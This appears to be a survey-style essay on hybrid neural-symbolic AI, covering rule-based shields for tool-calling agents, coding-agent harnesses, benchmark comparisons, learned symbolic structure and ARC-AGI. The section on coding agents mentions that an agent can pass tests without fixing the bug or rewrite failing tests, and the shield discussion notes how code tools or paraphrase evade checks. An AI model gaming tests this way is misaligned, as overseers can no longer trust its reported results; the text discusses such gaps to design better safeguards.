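Language-model agents that act through software are in some ways easier to check than robots. Every tool call has a name and arguments, such as a recipient, a file or a price, and an ordinary program can compare them with a rule before it executes the call. In temporal logic, a company could require that an agent that has opened a customer's file never sends an email outside the company afterwards:

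```
G (open_customer_file → G (not send_external_email))
```

Such rules may also require planning ahead. Suppose a travel agent program has a budget of €500 and must book a hotel for every flight. A €350 flight fits the budget, but if the hotel can cost up to €200, the agent may book the flight and then be unable to book a hotel within the budget. A filter that checks only the running total would approve the flight, while a shield with a model of hotel prices would reject any flight above €300.

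The rule is exact only when the tool call contains the information the rule needs. A program can check the address on an email, but it cannot reliably tell whether a paraphrase in the text reveals something confidential. If another language model judges the text, the guarantee is only as reliable as that model's judgement. A tool that runs arbitrary code is also hard to control, because one call can hide many actions.

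One way to check code is to work out its effects before running it. Livshits describes Astrogator, a system by Councilman and colleagues that checks computer administration programs written by language models. The user states the desired result in a formal language that is meant to be readable. Astrogator translates this statement and the program into a simplified model of the computer, which tracks changes such as new files and installed software. It then checks whether the two agree. A knowledge base supplies details such as the Apache web server's package name on Red Hat Linux, "httpd".

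In a test with 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. So at most 8% of the incorrect programs could have passed, but a system that runs only verified programs would reject 17% of the correct ones. If people instead decide what to do with the unverified programs, the protection depends on how careful they are, which is the same weakness Livshits sees in ARc.

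Livshits would prefer to enforce hard security rules while the model writes the code, for example by requiring a check before every access to a list. This is difficult with a model that writes one token at a time. A filter cannot reject a half-finished program for failing to remove dangerous characters from a user's input, because later code may still remove them. Livshits favours diffusion models, which draft a whole program and then refine it, because a checker can examine the complete draft at each stage.

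## Coding agents and the dispute over whether networks need symbolic parts

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that works on a software project through a harness, the program around the model that runs its tools. Checking a half-written program for security flaws is hard, so coding agents mostly finish a draft, run it and read the result. They have become evidence in an old dispute over whether neural networks need symbolic parts. Coding agents combine a network with a great deal of conventional software, so one side can credit their success to the network and the other to the software.

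### From a request to a tested edit

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of €50 or more, but a customer who spent exactly €50 had to pay for delivery. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix this.

1. The harness sends the model the request, the project's written instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model asks for a search for "free_delivery". The harness runs the search and returns the exact result: line 12 of `delivery.py` reads `if total > 50:`.
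3. The model proposes changing `>` to `>=`. The harness compares the proposal with its permission rules and edits the file.
4. The model asks for the tests. The harness runs them and reports that 41 pass and one, about vouchers, fails.
5. The model changes another line and runs the tests again. When they all pass, it stops.

This is the propose-and-check loop of LLM-Modulo with a weaker checker. A planner's verifier tests every move against the full rules, but a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought of. If no test includes an order that a voucher reduces to €49, the agent can pass every test without fixing the voucher error. It can also rewrite a failing test so that it passes, unless the harness forbids edits to the test files.

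Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* describes how engineers improve a harness largely by reacting to failures. If the agent breaks a project convention, they add the convention to AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for the model. If it runs a destructive command, they add a hook, a small program that blocks the command next time. If it gets lost in a forty-step task, they split the work between a planner and an executor. If it keeps declaring broken code finished, they feed type checker errors back into the loop.

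The hook is a stronger remedy than a line in AGENTS.md. Like a shield, it works whatever the model proposes, as long as it recognises the command. The line in AGENTS.md is only more text in the prompt, and the model might not follow it.

### The same model in different harnesses

Several comparisons from 2026 kept the model fixed and changed the harness. In *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, qepo17 (2026) copied six results for Claude Opus 4.6 from the public leaderboard of a benchmark in which agents work in a real command-line terminal. Vaughan (2026) reports results from Claw-SWE-Bench, another coding benchmark. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses.

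| Benchmark | Model | What changed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code replaced by ForgeCode | 58.0% → 81.8% |
| Claw-SWE-Bench | GLM 5.1 | Minimal adapter for the harness OpenClaw replaced by the full one | 19.1% → 73.4% |
| Claw-SWE-Bench | Qwen 3.6-flash | Choice of harness | 27.4 points between best and worst |
| 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro | Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 | Choice among three harnesses | 0 to 8 points apart |

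Changing the model on Claw-SWE-Bench moved the score by up to 29.4 points, and changing the harness mattered almost as much. The 54-point jump for GLM 5.1 is harder to interpret, because a minimal adapter may lose correct work by submitting the patch in an unusable form. Vats and Golev found that harnesses differed by at most four tasks out of 50, which suggests that reasonably complete harnesses solve similar numbers of tasks. But the tokens those harnesses used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

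Much of what a harness contributes is also not reasoning. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness that kept the same record of the work. One version always sent the model the full conversation. The other mechanically shortened old tool results as the input filled up, and reacted when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Results differed greatly on tasks that filled the model's input, although neither version contained a solver or a rule about programming.

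Removing the tools is a more direct way to measure their value. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 lost more than half of its score on the Endless Exam, though the token limits also differed.

### The case for hybrids

Belle and Marcus list six limits of purely neural models:

- They recognise patterns well but struggle with reasoning that combines parts into larger structures, and they cannot effectively tell causes from correlations.
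- They need more data than many applications have.
- They do not easily take in expert knowledge or common sense.
- It is hard to understand how they reach a particular prediction.
- Their predictions may violate constraints.
- They get worse, sometimes catastrophically, when conditions differ from those in training.

Belle and Marcus consider these limits important and perhaps impossible to fix. They emphasize operations such as substituting one variable for another, or concluding that A is taller than C because A is taller than B and B is taller than C. A logic program does this for any names, while a language model may do well on familiar cases and fail on slight variations. They infer that a solver separate from the language model is unavoidable. They conclude that hybrids are likely necessary for progress, mainly because reliable answers about the world require an explicit model of it.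 They do not consider hybrids sufficient, because formal methods can, for example, miss harms that nobody knows how to quantify.

In spring 2026, after Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus declared in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the product vindicated this view. The post describes a 3,167-line piece of code with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep, and compares it to the if-then programs of classical AI. Marcus argued that Anthropic wrote this code because language models are too erratic for exact pattern matching, and that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. On X, Marcus counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

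The leaderboard results partly support this claim, since they show that conventional code around the model can add a lot. But of the six harnesses that qepo17 listed for Opus 4.6, Claude Code had the lowest score, so the particular conditions in its symbolic code, which Marcus admits is "a mess", are a poor explanation for its success.

The comparison with classical AI is also loose. MYCIN's rules contained the medical knowledge, whereas the conditions in a harness mostly handle messages, permissions and errors. Claude Code's knowledge of programming is in the network.

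### The case against building knowledge in

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known opposing argument in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton points to a recurring pattern in the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it eventually outperforms the program.

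The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made.

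Sutton names learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. Search through chess positions is a symbolic method, so his argument is against hand-written knowledge, not symbols. His warning applies to the expert system XCON, which had thousands of hand-written rules, but not to a Python interpreter, which contains no knowledge of the problem it is used to solve. Someone can therefore accept Sutton's argument and still give every model an interpreter.

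Another objection is that tool use proves nothing about networks. In 2025, Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that newer models owed part of their success to code execution. In the Hacker News discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called this argument a surrender and wrote that if giving a model Python counts as a win for symbolic AI, AI companies have been winning since 2022. Another replied that the concession was significant because leaders in the field had long dismissed the need for symbolic parts.

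Behind these exchanges are three separate questions:

- Does a tool count as part of the system that uses it?
- Do people have to build the symbols in, or can a network learn them?
- Does the symbolic part make the system more able, cheaper or easier to trust?

### Where the system ends

On one view, a model that calls an interpreter is still just a neural network. The interpreter is part of its environment, in the same way that a calculator is separate from the brain of the person using it.

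The comparison is fair if the aim is to measure the network. It is less useful to a customer who wants a correct refund, because the customer depends on the whole system. It may also weaken its supporters' case, because people use calculators to avoid being slow and making mistakes. Treating the tool as separate from the mind doesn't show that the mind can do without it.

The widest definition of a hybrid has the opposite problem, because it counts any system that uses conventional code. An ordinary program picks each token from a language model's probabilities, and a reader commenting on Marcus's post points out that even GPT-3's makers used simple text matching to flag bad content. By this definition, every chatbot has always been neurosymbolic, and no product could ever count as evidence against the need for hybrids. Mättas and colleagues use a stricter definition that at least excludes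 some systems, since it requires the symbols to have defined operations that take part in the inference. An experiment that removes the interpreter is more informative than either definition, because its result does not depend on how the system is classified.

### Symbols that a network learns

A neural network represents a sentence as a vector, a list of numbers with no visible words or grammar. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether these vectors still have a symbolic structure.

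The difficulty is word order. Suppose that the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). If a network simply added them up, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would both contain (4, 3). A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s, avoids this by giving each position a vector too. The words are called fillers and the positions roles. One multiplies every number in the filler by every number in its role, which gives a small table, and then adds up the tables. With (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, and leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

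| | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The general formula is

E = W (Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where f_i is a filler, r_i its role and ⊗ the multiplication just described. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. A real vector can therefore have this structure even if its numbers look random to a person.

The researchers' method, DISCOVER, starts with a guess about the roles, such as each letter's position in a list. Training then adjusts the filler and role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors. To test the formula, the researchers replace the network's vectors with the formula's. If the answers stay correct, the formula has captured what the network uses.

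On small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters, this method gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time in all ten runs when the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list. It failed badly when every letter had the same role, as expected, because a formula with only one role cannot represent order.

The main experiment used GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of grammatical rewriting. The researchers replaced the model's vectors in every layer for the whole problem, except those for fixed text such as the instructions. With roles suited to each task, accuracy was at most 2.4 points below the unmodified model's.

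#### Editing one symbol

A formula could match a network's vectors without describing how the network uses them. McCoy and colleagues therefore edited the vectors one part at a time. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. They subtracted the formula's vector for "3 in this position" and added its vector for "8 in this position". The model should then answer −34, the result of −2 + 8 × −4. Edits of this type produced the expected answer 97.8% of the time. In another test, they edited the vectors for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" to move "polite" from the tourists to the economists, and the model rewrote the sentence as if the input had described polite economists. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

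The formula also predicted vectors for combinations that the researchers had left out when fitting it, such as a word that had never appeared as the subject. This suggests that the networks combine words and positions systematically instead of storing each pair separately. For GPT-OSS, the formula worked on every task except arithmetic.

These results contradict the view that networks succeed without any symbolic structure. They also count against the view that people must build the structure in, since nobody did. McCoy and colleagues favour an intermediate position, limitivism, which holds that networks closely but imperfectly approximate symbol systems. Their most striking evidence comes from a decoder they trained to rebuild a sentence from the vector at its full stop. For GPT-OSS, the decoder was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with the formula's cleaner versions.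 The decoder had apparently learned to rely on a structure that the model represents only roughly.

The method has limits. The researchers had to guess the roles in advance, and the problems were short and followed fixed patterns. The formula describes the finished vectors, not how the network computes them. McCoy and colleagues also note that networks often fail on new combinations, such as "hedgehog" as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. And the structure may have come from the training data, since people used symbols to write that text and code, and learning symbols from their work is easier than inventing them.

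### ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet started in 2019, is a good test for both sides because each puzzle has its own rule. In the first two versions, the solver receives two to six pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. Most people can solve most of the puzzles.

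In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) predicted that deep learning alone would not be enough to beat ARC-AGI. They proposed adding program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), NVARC won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with a score of 24.03%, by continuing to train its network during the test and making heavy use of synthetic data. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% on the same benchmark a year later, with four teams above 85%.

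Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a top-ranked system in which several agents, all running a compressed open language model, write programs for a puzzle and test them in separate workspaces. Another stage inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard without internet access and within the contest's limits on hardware and time.

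This is deep learning combined with program synthesis, as Knoop and Chollet recommended. However, the network learned to write the programs, and people had to supply only one symbolic part, a general-purpose interpreter. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component, so the score does not show how much the interpreter contributed.

Results from networks without an interpreter weaken the claim that deep learning is not enough. GPT-6 Astra scored 55% on ARC-AGI-2 with no written steps and no tools, more than twice the winning score of 2025. Its score would have been much lower if networks were as limited in structured reasoning and unfamiliar conditions as Belle and Marcus describe. Such limits would also have made it unlikely that language models could win gold medals at the mathematical olympiad without a proof checker, as they did. These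 results don't show that networks are reliable, but they do show that several kinds of problem no longer require a symbolic component, as they once seemed to.

#### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses for Astra. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

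| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

The better harness raised the score by 36 to 60 points and lowered the cost. According to ARC Prize, the two harnesses differ in what they preserve. Neither adds a solver, so large effects from a harness are weak evidence for symbolic reasoning in both games and programming.

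ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned the games into compact symbolic models. It wrote down their mechanics as logical rules, invented its own shorthand for the state of the game and used this to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models, but said the key open question is how robust this ability is.

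Astra's notes support Marcus on the value of explicit models, but they count against the idea that engineers must supply those models, because a network wrote the notes. The notes differ from a solver's formulas because nothing forces the next move to follow from them. Frieder's agents come closer to a conventional hybrid on these games. They record confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files, along with scripts they can rerun. This system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

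### AlexNot

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a solver without any neural network. Their program, AlexNot, looks for a short program that reproduces the examples. A program that stored every "after" grid would make no errors but would be long, whereas "mirror the grid from left to right" is short, so AlexNot selects it if it fits. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, varying promising programs and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search towards ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement and counting.

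| System | What it uses | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | Network | 7% |
| AlexNot | Symbolic program | 13.33% |
| NVARC | Network | 24.03% |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | Both | 31.53% |
| Frieder's agents | Network that writes and tests programs | 87.22% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so only large gaps between them are meaningful. Case and Danger compared AlexNot's 13.33% with the three best scores of 2025, the third of which was 12.64%, but AlexNot was tested on public puzzles and the other three scores came from private ones.

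Adding AlexNot to NVARC raised the score by 7.5 points, so AlexNot must have solved some puzzles that NVARC missed. If both systems performed about the same on all the sets, NVARC would have missed roughly half of the puzzles that AlexNot solved. Different methods make different mistakes, which is a good reason to combine them even if one is weaker.

A year later, though, this combination's advantage looks small next to the competition's new scores. A program with built-in concepts helped a mediocre network, but a better network with a general tool then outscored both, much as Sutton would expect. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They present AlexNot as a proof of concept and also used a version of it to recover differential equations from sparse, noisy data.

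### Ability, cost and trust

The best argument for AlexNot is its low cost. Each puzzle takes about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time, which costs $0.000035. Case and Danger say this is over 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 winners, which implies that the winners cost about 18 cents per puzzle.

The size of the cost gap depends on which network AlexNot is compared with. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained the small transformer in the table above in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The whole run, on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, cost 67 cents. AlexNot could attempt 240 puzzles for less than one cent, so it is still much cheaper, but by a factor closer to a hundred than to thousands.

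Marcus likewise argues that neural networks are an inefficient substitute for a planning algorithm. The energy figures from the Tower of Hanoi robot experiment support this. However, the cost of running a symbolic program excludes the work of writing it, which is what made expert systems expensive. A language model can now write a suitable program once, and an interpreter can then run it a million times for almost nothing, so the symbolic part still saves money even if no person designed it.

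The new scores affect the argument from trust the least. Even a very accurate network can violate a constraint in a particular answer, and symbols inside the network do not remove this risk. An edit that works 90.3% of the time shows that a symbol influences the answer, but a sound solver applies its rules every time. A hook that blocks the delete command is worth having for a company that must never delete a customer's records, even if the model has never tried to.

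A more capable system can also be harder to trust. Astra's nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended on an internal reasoning state that outsiders cannot read, but it did much worse when it had to rely on notes they could read. Frieder's agents and AlexNot produce programs that a person can inspect, whether a network or an evolutionary search wrote them.

Such a program can pass every example without implementing the intended rule. If the shape that disappears is both red and the largest in every example, "delete the red shape" and "delete the largest shape" both fit. The interpreter will accept either program, but a person can read the code to see which rule it applies before relying on it.
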